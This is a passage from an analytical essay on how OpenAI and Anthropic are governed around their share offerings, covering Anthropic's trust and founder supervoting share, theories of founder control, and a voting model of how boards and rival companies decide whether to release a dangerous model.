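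The restructuring removed the caps and gave all shareholders ordinary stock. The mission now has strict priority only on safety and security, and the nonprofit has no special right to govern artificial general intelligence beyond its powers over safety and the board. In return, the nonprofit received a much larger ordinary stake than the roughly 2% that the press reported in 2023. Whether this was a fair exchange is disputed. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit should have received more than half of the company, because it was giving up its claim on the enormous profits OpenAI would make if it succeeded.

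The old profit caps also weakened the financial case for racing, because investors gained nothing from profits above them. Investors now share in all of OpenAI's growth. But the attorneys general now have more specific promises to enforce and regular meetings, so public oversight may be more active even though the nonprofit's authority is narrower.

### Plans for a share offering

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a share offering in June 2026 (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing work on safety and alignment (Stan, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, 2026). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation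 of $1.25 trillion, and that it lowered its targets for both the amount and the valuation because investors showed less interest than it expected.

The Foundation could keep control of OpenAI after a stock market listing by holding on to its Class N shares while the public bought ordinary ones. OpenAI would then probably count as a controlled company, but the California memorandum would still require a majority of independent directors and independent committees for audit, pay and nominations.

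New shares issued in the offering would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the stock, making it easier for other shareholders to reach the two-thirds vote needed to remove a PBC director. Executives would also have to explain a delayed model to a much larger group of investors, who could sell their shares the same day. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will remain in force after the offering.

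## Anthropic's trust and its founders' controlling share

Anthropic went public in November 2026, before OpenAI, and adopted a new charter to do so. Two bodies now share control of the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Founder LLC, owned by seven co-founders, holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

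Anthropic wrote a first version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and announced the present form in 2023. The founders got extra votes only later, with the public offering. Before the offering, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from pressure by outside shareholders.

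### Five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of common stock, only two of which carry a claim on the company's profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General shareholder matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
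| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | General shareholder matters, including the other directors, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

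Class N stock keeps Anthropic's biggest outside investors out of general votes. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company's stock after the offering and Google owned 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, also bought $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale alongside the offering. If one of these investors sells its Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and the buyer can vote them.

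Investors without votes can still have influence. Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and about $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Several of its shareholders are also its suppliers, and their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner points out that these terms are not evidence that any supplier has put pressure on the company. But whoever holds the votes, a long delay to a model would reduce the revenue Anthropic needs for these payments.

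### How a board election works

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust alone fills four of them, through its Class T share. The other three are filled by a general vote, in which the Class F share has more voting power than all the Class A shares combined.

The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the total votes, so its number of votes changes with the number of Class A votes. If the Class A shares carry *A* votes, the Class F share carries (0.501 / 0.499) × *A*, or about 1.004*A*. With 10 billion Class A shares, it would have about 10.04 billion votes. If every Class A holder opposed the founders' candidates, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. In practice the margin would be wider. If the holders of only 80% of the Class A shares voted, the founders would have about 56% of the votes cast, even before voting their own Class A shares.

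This formula also keeps new shares from diluting the founders' majority, a protection Mark Zuckerberg's majority at Meta lacks. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would gain slightly more than a billion votes.

The trust can therefore choose four directors, the founders three, and public shareholders none. Delaware law prevents the founders from using their majority to remove the trust's directors without cause.

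The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is less secure than it appears. According to Zinner, one of those four seats needs an additional approval. If that approval were refused, the trust could fill only three seats by its own decision, the same number as the founders.

The trust also needs to keep its seats filled. Jay Kreps, who held one of its four board seats, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. While the seat was empty, the trust's directors could not outvote the others on an ordinary business decision such as a model release.

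### When the founders disagree, give away shares or leave

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. A majority of the members decides how to vote the Class F share, so four people can control it, as Wise (2026) observes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

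If the members cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A votes in proportion. For example, if the Class A votes split 60 to 40 in favor of a proposal, the Class F votes do too, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total. The Class A shareholders therefore decide when the founders deadlock, which gives the founders a strong reason to settle their differences before a vote.

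The founders do not need to own much of Anthropic to keep this power. Each has about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. Together they own a little under a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of this stake, and could give away up to 98% and still keep a say over the Class F vote. If all seven gave away 98%, they would decide Anthropic's general votes with about 0.2% of its stock.

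Giving away their wealth would reduce the founders' financial incentive to rush a release. It would also reduce what they lose if the company fails, so their caution would depend more on their beliefs and reputations. For now, they each have a stake worth billions of dollars and therefore a large financial interest in the company's decisions, even though the Class F share itself carries no money.

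The Class F share ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. If only three remain, two of them could control the vote. But the founders' power eventually expires, whereas Elon Musk's heirs could inherit his high-vote shares in SpaceX.

When the Class F share ends, Anthropic's directors will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. Public shareholders would then gain real influence over the seats that the trust does not fill, but they could not win them all at one meeting. Staggered terms make hostile takeovers harder. Anthropic has a reason to want this protection because it has long warned that powerful AI could fall into authoritarian hands. But staggered terms would also make it harder for shareholders to replace careless directors.

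### How the trust chooses its trustees

Anthropic's board selected the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen new trustees by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Before making an appointment, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, and Anthropic uses the resulting exemption from Nasdaq's independence rules to include her on the committee.

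Notice gives a founder the chance to object before the trustees commit themselves, but not a veto. The annual terms let trustees drop an ineffective colleague quickly. They could also discourage dissent, because a trustee who is often in the minority needs the others' votes to stay.

Four of the trust's five seats were occupied when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, and is the only original trustee still serving. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

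Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. This should rule out paying them in Anthropic stock, as companies often pay directors. On this point the trust is better insulated than the OpenAI Foundation, which has a large stake in OpenAI and a board that overlaps with OpenAI's.

The trustees' expertise is easier to criticize. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four current trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, though the first group included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Generalists can still ask whether executives followed their own rules, and people with established careers elsewhere may find it easier to defy a company. But they will find it harder to judge a safety test and may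 have to rely on Anthropic's own researchers to explain it.

### What the trustees can do

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies the trust authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. The trustees' influence therefore comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the board to block the release or replace the directors they chose with people who would, though the new directors would not have to obey them.

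Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The evidence from the charter suggests a weaker power. loops found that Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the sale of a majority of the shares. The trustees could then ask their directors to intervene. Anthropic also described these provisions in 2023 as a right to notice. Releasing a model to customers is different from transferring it, so the trustees may depend on directors or executives to tell them about a worrying release.

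OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power because it can halt a release itself. Anthropic's closest counterpart is its board's safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed Narasimhan, and loops infers from the allocation of seats that it appointed Liddell too. Any authority the committee has to stop a model depends on majority support from the board.

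Anthropic never intended the trust to make routine decisions. In its 2023 announcement, it expected the trustees to deal with extreme events and long-range questions, for example by ensuring that executives had incentives to test models carefully instead of trying to be first to market. This division of labor is reasonable if problems develop slowly, but it works less well when the company has to decide about a dangerous model within days.

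### Who can change the trust's powers

The trust can protect Anthropic's mission only if the people it restrains cannot easily take away its powers. In 2023 Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. It also created "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company explained that the trust was an experiment and that people rarely get such a design right the first time. The required majorities were to rise as the trust gained more board seats, but Anthropic did not give their size in its announcement.

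This override is a serious weakness in a mission-bound structure. A delay that cost shareholders a lot of money would be the most likely reason for them to unite against the trustees.

The company's charter offered more protection. Under an earlier version, at least 75% of the board had to approve any change to its provisions on the trust, according to *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Once the trust had chosen three of five directors, a change would have needed four votes, including at least two of those three. But this rule covered only the charter, not the trust agreement, which governs the trust itself.

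By October 2026 the charter contained no way for other shareholders to overrule the trust, loops found. Turning the Class T share into an ordinary share required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. Any surviving override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A voting agreement that the trust was apparently allowed to join, and that might limit its choice of directors, was also not public. The Wall Street Journal reported on October 22, four days before Anthropic published its prospectus, that the company still had not disclosed the trust's terms.

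Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The cover page is consistent with this reading, because it gives employees a special class of stock, Class E, and excludes the co-founders from it. Popular AI describes the class as voting on specified protections, but the cover page refers only to "certain limited matters". That phrase is too vague to confirm that ending or weakening the trust is one of them, or to establish what majority of employees would have to agree.

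If he is right, Anthropic has moved the power to override the trust from investors to insiders. If a delay hurt the share price, outside shareholders could no longer strip the trust of its powers. Employees also know more about the models than most investors do, and many may have joined because of the company's mission. But the founders are their employers, and any employee who owns Anthropic stock would also lose money from a long delay. The trustees would therefore be very vulnerable in a dispute with popular founders, even though they would be well protected from outside shareholders.

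The founders would gain power even if the old shareholder override survived unchanged. If the override depended on the general vote, no supermajority could form without the Class F share, so the founders could block all other shareholders from overruling the trust. The founders would also start with most of the votes needed to overrule the trust themselves. If the threshold were 75%, for example, they would need just under half of the Class A votes, some of which they already hold.

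According to KSL, Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share ending or passing to someone not bound by its mission. The directors would then still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, which would leave a great deal to the directors' judgment.

Outsiders need the full trust agreement and voting agreement to know how much protection the trustees have, and loops argued that Anthropic should publish both. OpenAI deserves the same criticism for withholding the contract that defines its safety committee's authority. Both sets of unpublished terms cover what happens when the trustees or the committee disagree with the company.

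### Mission-bound and founder-controlled

Anthropic now combines both forms of governance, and the founders and the trust have power over different decisions.

The board has the final legal say over a model's release, so the trust has more power than the founders over that decision if it fills all four of its seats and its directors agree. Those four directors could also dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. Unlike Zuckerberg at Meta, Anthropic's founders could not respond by voting the directors out. They would have to persuade the trustees to reverse the decision, find a way to overrule the trustees, or rely on the threat that they and other employees would leave.

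A sale of the company would need the consent of both the board and the shareholders, so the trust's directors and the founders could each block it. Giving up public benefit status should face the same double check, because under Delaware law the board must propose a charter change before shareholders can approve it. xAI had no such double check when it dropped its public benefit status.

Outside investors have lost the most compared with the 2023 design, which gave investors in the company's later funding rounds a director of their own. In early October 2026, Yasmin Razavi held that seat, and the Amodeis held the two seats that common shareholders filled. The founders can now decide who holds all three. The trust has gone from having no directors to choosing a majority of the board, as Anthropic had promised it would by 2027.

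Anthropic justifies the new arrangement by saying that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Its 2023 argument for the trust also supports limiting investors' power. The company argued then that AI could create enormous externalities, while shareholders' rights to elect, remove and sue directors all push boards towards profit. A public offering brings in many more such shareholders. If the Class F share did not exist, they could elect three directors and pass resolutions against the company's policies.

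This argument justifies keeping votes away from investors, but it does not explain why the founders should have them. Anthropic could have given the general majority to the trust as well. The founders know the technology and have a long commitment to the company, but they also run it, and some of the decisions that need checking will be their own. Wise complains that public shareholders have to trust that the founders are suitable, since they cannot change the arrangement however they vote. The wider public is in the same position, but has no shares to sell.

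Dividing power this way has a reasonable defense. Trustees who controlled everything might misjudge the technology, and nobody could correct them. Founders with three board seats can argue against a mistake but can't impose their own view. This defense holds only if the trust can win when it disagrees with the founders, which depends on the terms for overruling the trust.

Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic while the Class F share lasts, and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. This is likely in practice, although on paper the trust already has the board majority. The founders control the company and its information day to day, and the trustees may be reluctant to use their indirect power against the people who built the company. The founders will probably still be at Anthropic to make the AI industry's most dangerous decisions if those come in the next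 few years.

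## The argument that founder control permits long-term risk and caution

A founder whom nobody can outvote can make decisions that other shareholders dislike. Defenders of founder control see this as its main benefit, because some good decisions look bad to investors for years. Holding back a dangerous AI model while rivals sell theirs could be one such decision.

### Idiosyncratic vision

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by the law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, gives the fullest version of the argument. Earlier theories mostly explained the desire for control by the chance to take more than a fair share of the company's money. Goshen and Hamdani argue that an honest founder would want control too. They use "idiosyncratic vision" to mean a founder's belief that a strategy, carried out in the founder's own way, will earn more than the market rate of return.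 If the founder is right, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares.

Investors often cannot check such a belief. It may rest on intuition, or on a secret that would lose its value if the founder shared it. Even people with the same facts can disagree about an untested idea. This tends to cause trouble midway through a project, when the product is late and the founder asks for more time and money. Investors cannot tell whether the problem is temporary or the founder is misleading them, so they may close a business that would have succeeded. A founder who foresees this will want control that investors cannot take away.

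Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first car company and wanted it to start selling immediately. Ford insisted on perfecting the design, and they shut the company down. At his second company he again resisted going straight into production, and the investors replaced him. He made sure he controlled the third, the Ford Motor Company. These were disputes about whether a product was ready, as a dispute over an AI release would be. But the investors who removed him from the second company did not do badly, since it was renamed Cadillac and successfully produced the car he had designed for it.

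A founder's freedom exposes investors to agency costs, the losses that arise when people who manage others' money do it badly or enrich themselves. Shareholders who can dismiss managers keep these costs down but leave little room for an unusual plan. Dual-class shares give the founder the most freedom and investors the least protection. Goshen and Hamdani think the best compromise is a founder who has most of the votes because he owns a similar proportion of the stock. Musk, who owns about 46% of SpaceX, is fairly close to this, but Zuckerberg owns only 13.5% of Meta.

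### Pressure from the stock market

Once a company is listed, its share price reflects what investors think of the founder's plan each day. If investors undervalue distant profits, managers will spend too little on projects that take years. Goshen and Hamdani cite a 1989 model by the economist Jeremy Stein, in which investors judge a company partly by its current results and managers respond by inflating them. They also cite a study by Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner, which found that companies invested less when executives' stock options paid out sooner.

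Google's founders made this argument when they created a new class of shares in 2012. They told shareholders that Android, the company's phone software, had taken more than three years to appear on its first handset and another three to reach critical mass.

Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that economists dispute how short-sighted markets are. Investors' recent treatment of AI companies suggests that they will pay for very distant returns. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its public offering, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), soon after reporting an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter. An AI founder therefore needs less protection to make large bets, at least while investors remain this enthusiastic. It is much less clear that investors would pay to keep a finished model unreleased.

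### Large bets and restraint

Arguments for founder control often claim both that it lets a founder make large bets and that it lets a founder show restraint, for example by delaying a release or turning down revenue. Cases like Android support only the first claim.

Goshen and Hamdani define idiosyncratic vision as a plan to make all the shareholders richer. Their theory thus covers restraint that the founder expects to be profitable, such as a delay that prevents an accident from ruining the company, but not a delay that protects the public at shareholders' lasting expense. They class pride, fame and personal satisfaction separately, as benefits that only the founder enjoys, and a founder's satisfaction at having protected strangers would presumably belong there too. Investors who accept the theory have therefore not agreed to pay for public-spirited caution, which needs another justification,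 such as a public benefit charter.

Control can also protect a mission by letting a founder refuse a sale. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Twitter in 2022. Even if its directors had thought Musk unsuitable to run a public forum, they would have had to accept his bid because it was far above their advisers' valuation of the company. Gadinis was explaining the purpose of public benefit status, but a founder with most of the votes could also have blocked the sale. An AI founder could do the same if a buyer planned to abandon the company's safety policies.

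The same votes can defeat shareholders who want more caution. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting activists who raised the subject at its annual meetings, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that a founder who is also chief executive may pursue a fanciful plan that increases the founder's personal impact and exposes the company to excessive risk.

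### A three-month delay in numbers

An example shows how much depends on the founder. Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion and has revenue of $17 billion a quarter, which is the revenue that *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Its safety team wants to delay a model by three months. Assume that the delay costs the full $17 billion. This is an extreme assumption because older models would still sell, but the company would also still have to pay many of its bills, including those for computing.

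Suppose also that a serious accident would wipe out the company's value. If the delay lowers the chance of an accident by *p*, it is worth *p* × $1.5 trillion to the shareholders, who gain overall if *p* is above 17/1,500, or about 1.1%. The chief executive has seen the test results and puts *p* at 2%, so the delay is worth $30 billion and leaves shareholders $13 billion better off. The shareholders, who have not seen the results, put *p* at 0.5%, so they value the delay at $7.5 billion and expect it to leave them $9.5 billion worse off.

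Dispersed shareholders cannot order a release, but they can vote out the directors who supported the delay, and directors who expect this may give way. A founder with Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes can keep the delay in place even if every other shareholder objects. But if the founder thinks the risk is trivial and the other shareholders are worried, the same 61% ensures that the release goes ahead.

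| Who favors the delay | Likely result with dispersed shareholders | Result with a controlling founder |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and shareholders | Delay | Delay |
| Chief executive only | Pressure to release | Delay |
| Shareholders only | Pressure to delay | Release |
| Neither | Release | Release |

The size of the founder's stake does not change the 1.1% threshold, because someone with 13.5% of the stock bears 13.5% of the cost and gets 13.5% of the benefit. But the founder's other motives, such as a desire to be first, matter more when the stake is smaller. If *p* is 2%, releasing the model immediately costs a founder with 13.5% of the stock an expected $1.8 billion, and one with 46% an expected $6 billion.

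Generosity also costs a founder less when their stake is small. Suppose *p* is only 0.5% but the founder wants to delay anyway, because an accident would hurt many people outside the company. The delay would cost a founder with 13.5% of the stock about $1.3 billion, and one with 46% about $4.4 billion. If Anthropic's seven founders had given away 98% of their shares, the delay would cost them about $19 million together. A founder with many votes and little stock can therefore act on almost any motive, good or bad, without losing much money.

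### How founders justify their control

Zuckerberg has claimed that founder control permits both long-term risk and caution. The Verge published a recording of a 2019 meeting in which he told employees that he would have lost his job several times without voting control. He described turning down Yahoo's $1 billion offer for Facebook, a bet on growth, when almost everyone around him wanted to accept. On a call in November 2017, he told investors that spending on security would reduce profits, and that protecting Facebook's users mattered more. Most founders' defenses of their control don't come this close to promising restraint.

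Musk's reasons have mainly concerned long projects. In a 2013 email to SpaceX's employees, he said he was reluctant to take the company public because its goal of settling Mars was so distant. In January 2024 he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of its votes. He said this would be enough to give him influence while still allowing other shareholders to overturn him. At SpaceX, other shareholders cannot overturn him because he has more than three times that percentage of the votes.

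Anthropic's founders make the most explicit case for restraint. Their prospectus warns investors that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". Including the long term goes beyond the usual claim that patience will eventually be profitable. The special share also had a practical purpose. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that without it, even the founders' combined stake would have given them limited influence once the public held shares.

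Other parts of the prospectus are less encouraging. Mowshowitz reads it as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He writes that the company supports slowing AI development across the industry but will not slow down alone, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. Voting control protects founders from shareholders but not from competitors, and a founder who thinks falling behind would be a disaster for safety may race as hard as one who only wants money.

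Goshen and Hamdani point out that investors who provide money in stages have some control over whether a project continues, however many votes the founder has. Frontier developers need enormous amounts of capital, so a founder who expects to raise more next year cannot entirely ignore what investors think of a delay this year.

### One person to blame

Founder control also makes it clear who is responsible. If Meta releases a dangerous model, Zuckerberg cannot plausibly say that the board forced him to. When executives, directors and trustees share authority, each can blame the others.

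Clear responsibility does not require founder control, however. Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that Anthropic's safety framework makes the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" jointly responsible for the final judgment on whether its risk assessments and release plans are adequate. If the case for release relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report. Sharma recommends that every AI company specify who can pause a release and who can override the pause, and require anyone overriding it to record their reasons first. A company with any form of ownership could adopt these rules.

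Blame is also a weak check if it has no consequences. A controlling founder can lose money and reputation, but other shareholders cannot dismiss him. Anthropic's trust has a similar problem. The trust agreement is now public because the company filed it with its October prospectus. Sharma found that outside shareholders can sue to enforce its terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. The founders' company has a separate right to enforce the agreement.

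The argument from speed is better. If a released model turned out to be helping people attack hospitals, the company might have to withdraw it within hours. Any chief executive could give that order, but one without voting control might hesitate, knowing that the board could later decide it was a costly overreaction. A controlling founder has less to fear from the board. However, *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that chief executives seen as uniquely valuable have great power over their boards even without formal control. Sam Altman, who has no voting control at OpenAI, may therefore be able to act almost as quickly as Zuckerberg. The same power also lets a chief executive release a model quickly, which adds to the risks of relying on one person's judgment.

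### Fading skill and time limits

Goshen and Hamdani explain why investors might accept founder control at the start. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, object to letting it continue forever. A founder may be the best person to lead a company when it goes public, but that advantage tends to fade as the founder ages and the business changes, while the founder's voting control remains. The founder also has little reason to give up control, even when that would benefit the company, because he would lose all the personal benefits of control and receive only a fraction of the company's gain.

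This objection applies to caution as well as to business skill. AI changes quickly, so a founder's technical understanding may go out of date sooner than a carmaker's. A founder's intentions can also change, and shareholders who accepted his control because he seemed careful cannot withdraw it if he becomes reckless.

Bebchuk and Kastiel propose a sunset clause, which ends the founder's extra votes after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder agree to extend them. Facebook listed in 2012, so a ten-year clause would have put Zuckerberg's control to a vote in 2022, and a fifteen-year clause would do so in 2027. Neither Meta nor SpaceX has such a clause. Anthropic's Class F share has an expiry provision that covers founders' departures but doesn't address a decline in the judgment of founders who stay.

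Opponents of compulsory time limits argue that investors knew what they were buying. *The Demonization of Dual Class Shares* (2019) defends the structure as a private bargain, and quotes the legal scholar Daniel Fischel's argument that selling shares with few or no votes can never harm the investors in a public offering, because the price reflects the terms. Investors do buy these shares, and Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. But a fair price compensates only the people who buy the shares, not those harmed by an AI model that the founder had the power to release.

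Sunset clauses have two weaknesses as a safety measure. A ten-year limit adopted in 2026 would leave founders in charge until 2036, and the most dangerous decisions about AI may come much sooner. The clause also leaves the decision on renewal to ordinary shareholders, whose impatience was the reason for protecting the founder. As the vote approached, a founder who wanted an extension would have good reason to please them by avoiding expensive delays. A company could instead transfer the founder's extra votes to mission guardians when the period ends, or let the guardians decide whether to renew them. Either option would keep the protection from short-term investors, provided the guardians were independent enough to refuse the founder.

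## The risk of one person's judgement governing development

When a controlling founder misjudges an ordinary product, the loss falls on shareholders, who chose to invest with that founder and can sell their shares. People harmed by a dangerous AI model usually made no such choice, and nobody else in the company can overrule the founder's judgement of how dangerous the model is to them.

### What the leaders say about the danger

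The heads of the leading developers disagree widely about that danger. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In September 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gave Amodei's range as 10% to 25%. Amodei warned against "doomerism" early that year in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), but by September he said "We need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

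Elon Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that the risk of catastrophe was 10% to 20%, according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026). Two months later he told China Media Group that the chance of a bad outcome was about 10%, according to Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026). In December remarks reported by Vedomosti's *Маск* (2026), he gave no number but said that AI, a world war or a natural disaster could always bring humanity close to extinction.

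Sam Altman's public position has changed the most. He once said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*). In July 2026 he called the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low" and refused to give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). In September he told Shontell that no gamble with humanity was acceptable, and that he would stand up to OpenAI's investors if he had to pause development.

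Mark Zuckerberg gives no figure for the risk of AI catastrophe. In August 2026, in *The Future is for Everyone*, he called it surprising that AI developers talked so much about doom, and asked why people who expected such harm would rush to build the technology. That is a fair question for Musk and Amodei, who both put the risk at 10% or more and continue to build. But Meta's own AI chief, Alexandr Wang, is also worried. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that in November he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint. If the two disagree, Zuckerberg can decide the matter because he controls the shareholder vote at Meta.

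These statements are hard to compare because things could go "really, really badly" without human extinction, and most of the estimates have no end date. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns against direct comparison for these reasons. Two estimates by Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation's board show how much the wording can matter. In September he put the risk of losing control of AI within a year at 4%. In November, according to Wilkins (2026) in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, he put the chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year at about 20%, counting death, enslavement and collateral damage. The second outcome is broader, but the difference is still large for estimates that one careful person made two months apart.

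One survey is easier to interpret because it defined the events it asked about as those causing more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the 272 researchers surveyed put the chance of AI's dangerous capabilities causing such an event by 2030 at 12%, even with efforts to reduce the risk. Averaging many answers does not make them right, though. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

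The leaders of frontier AI companies know more about their models than almost anyone, yet they disagree about whether the danger is very low or as high as one in four. Some of them must be badly wrong, and when a founder controls a company, its decisions depend on whether that founder is one of them.

### One judge and a majority

A simple model shows what a company gains by asking more people, using assumptions from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). Suppose that releasing an AI model would be harmful, with a true value of −1 on a scale where zero means no net effect. A judge sees this value plus a random error, which is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The judge approves the release if the result is above zero, which requires an error greater than +1. This happens with probability *p*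 = 15.9%.

If three judges vote and their errors are independent, a majority approves the harmful release when two or all three are wrong, which has a probability of 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or 6.8%. With seven judges, the probability falls to 1.5%.

Majority voting reduces the risk of blocking a beneficial release as well as the risk of approving a harmful one. If the release were beneficial, with a value of +1, one judge would wrongly block it 15.9% of the time, and a majority of seven would do so only 1.5% of the time.

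These figures assume that the judges' errors are independent, meaning that if one judge is too optimistic, the others are no more likely to be. A founder who chooses the board can easily make this assumption false. If six directors always adopt the founder's view, a board of seven makes the same mistakes as the founder alone and approves the harmful release 15.9% of the time. If the directors think for themselves, but half the variance of each one's error comes from a source they all share, such as the founder's optimism or the same flawed test report, a majority of seven approves the release about 10% of the time, which is closer to the rate for one person than to the rate for seven independent judges.

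Mission-bound companies can have the same problem. Anthropic's seven founders have worked together for years, so their votes on the Class F share are probably not seven independent judgments. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, Altman or his designee makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then halt the release. If a chief executive and three independent reviewers each err 15.9% of the time, and the reviewers decide every release by majority, a harmful release gets past both the chief executive and the reviewers only 1.1% of the time. If the committee doesn't hear about the problem, the figure is 15.9% again.

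### Five companies and the unilateralist's curse

The public is exposed to every developer's mistakes. If five companies face the same decision and each decides independently, the chance that at least one releases the harmful model is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, where *p* is now each company's chance of approving it.

| How each company decides | Chance that a given company releases | Chance that at least one of five releases |
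|---|---|---|
| One person | 15.9% | 58% |
| Majority of seven, half of the error variance shared | About 10% | About 41% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 6.8% | 30% |
| Majority of seven, independent errors | 1.5% | 7% |

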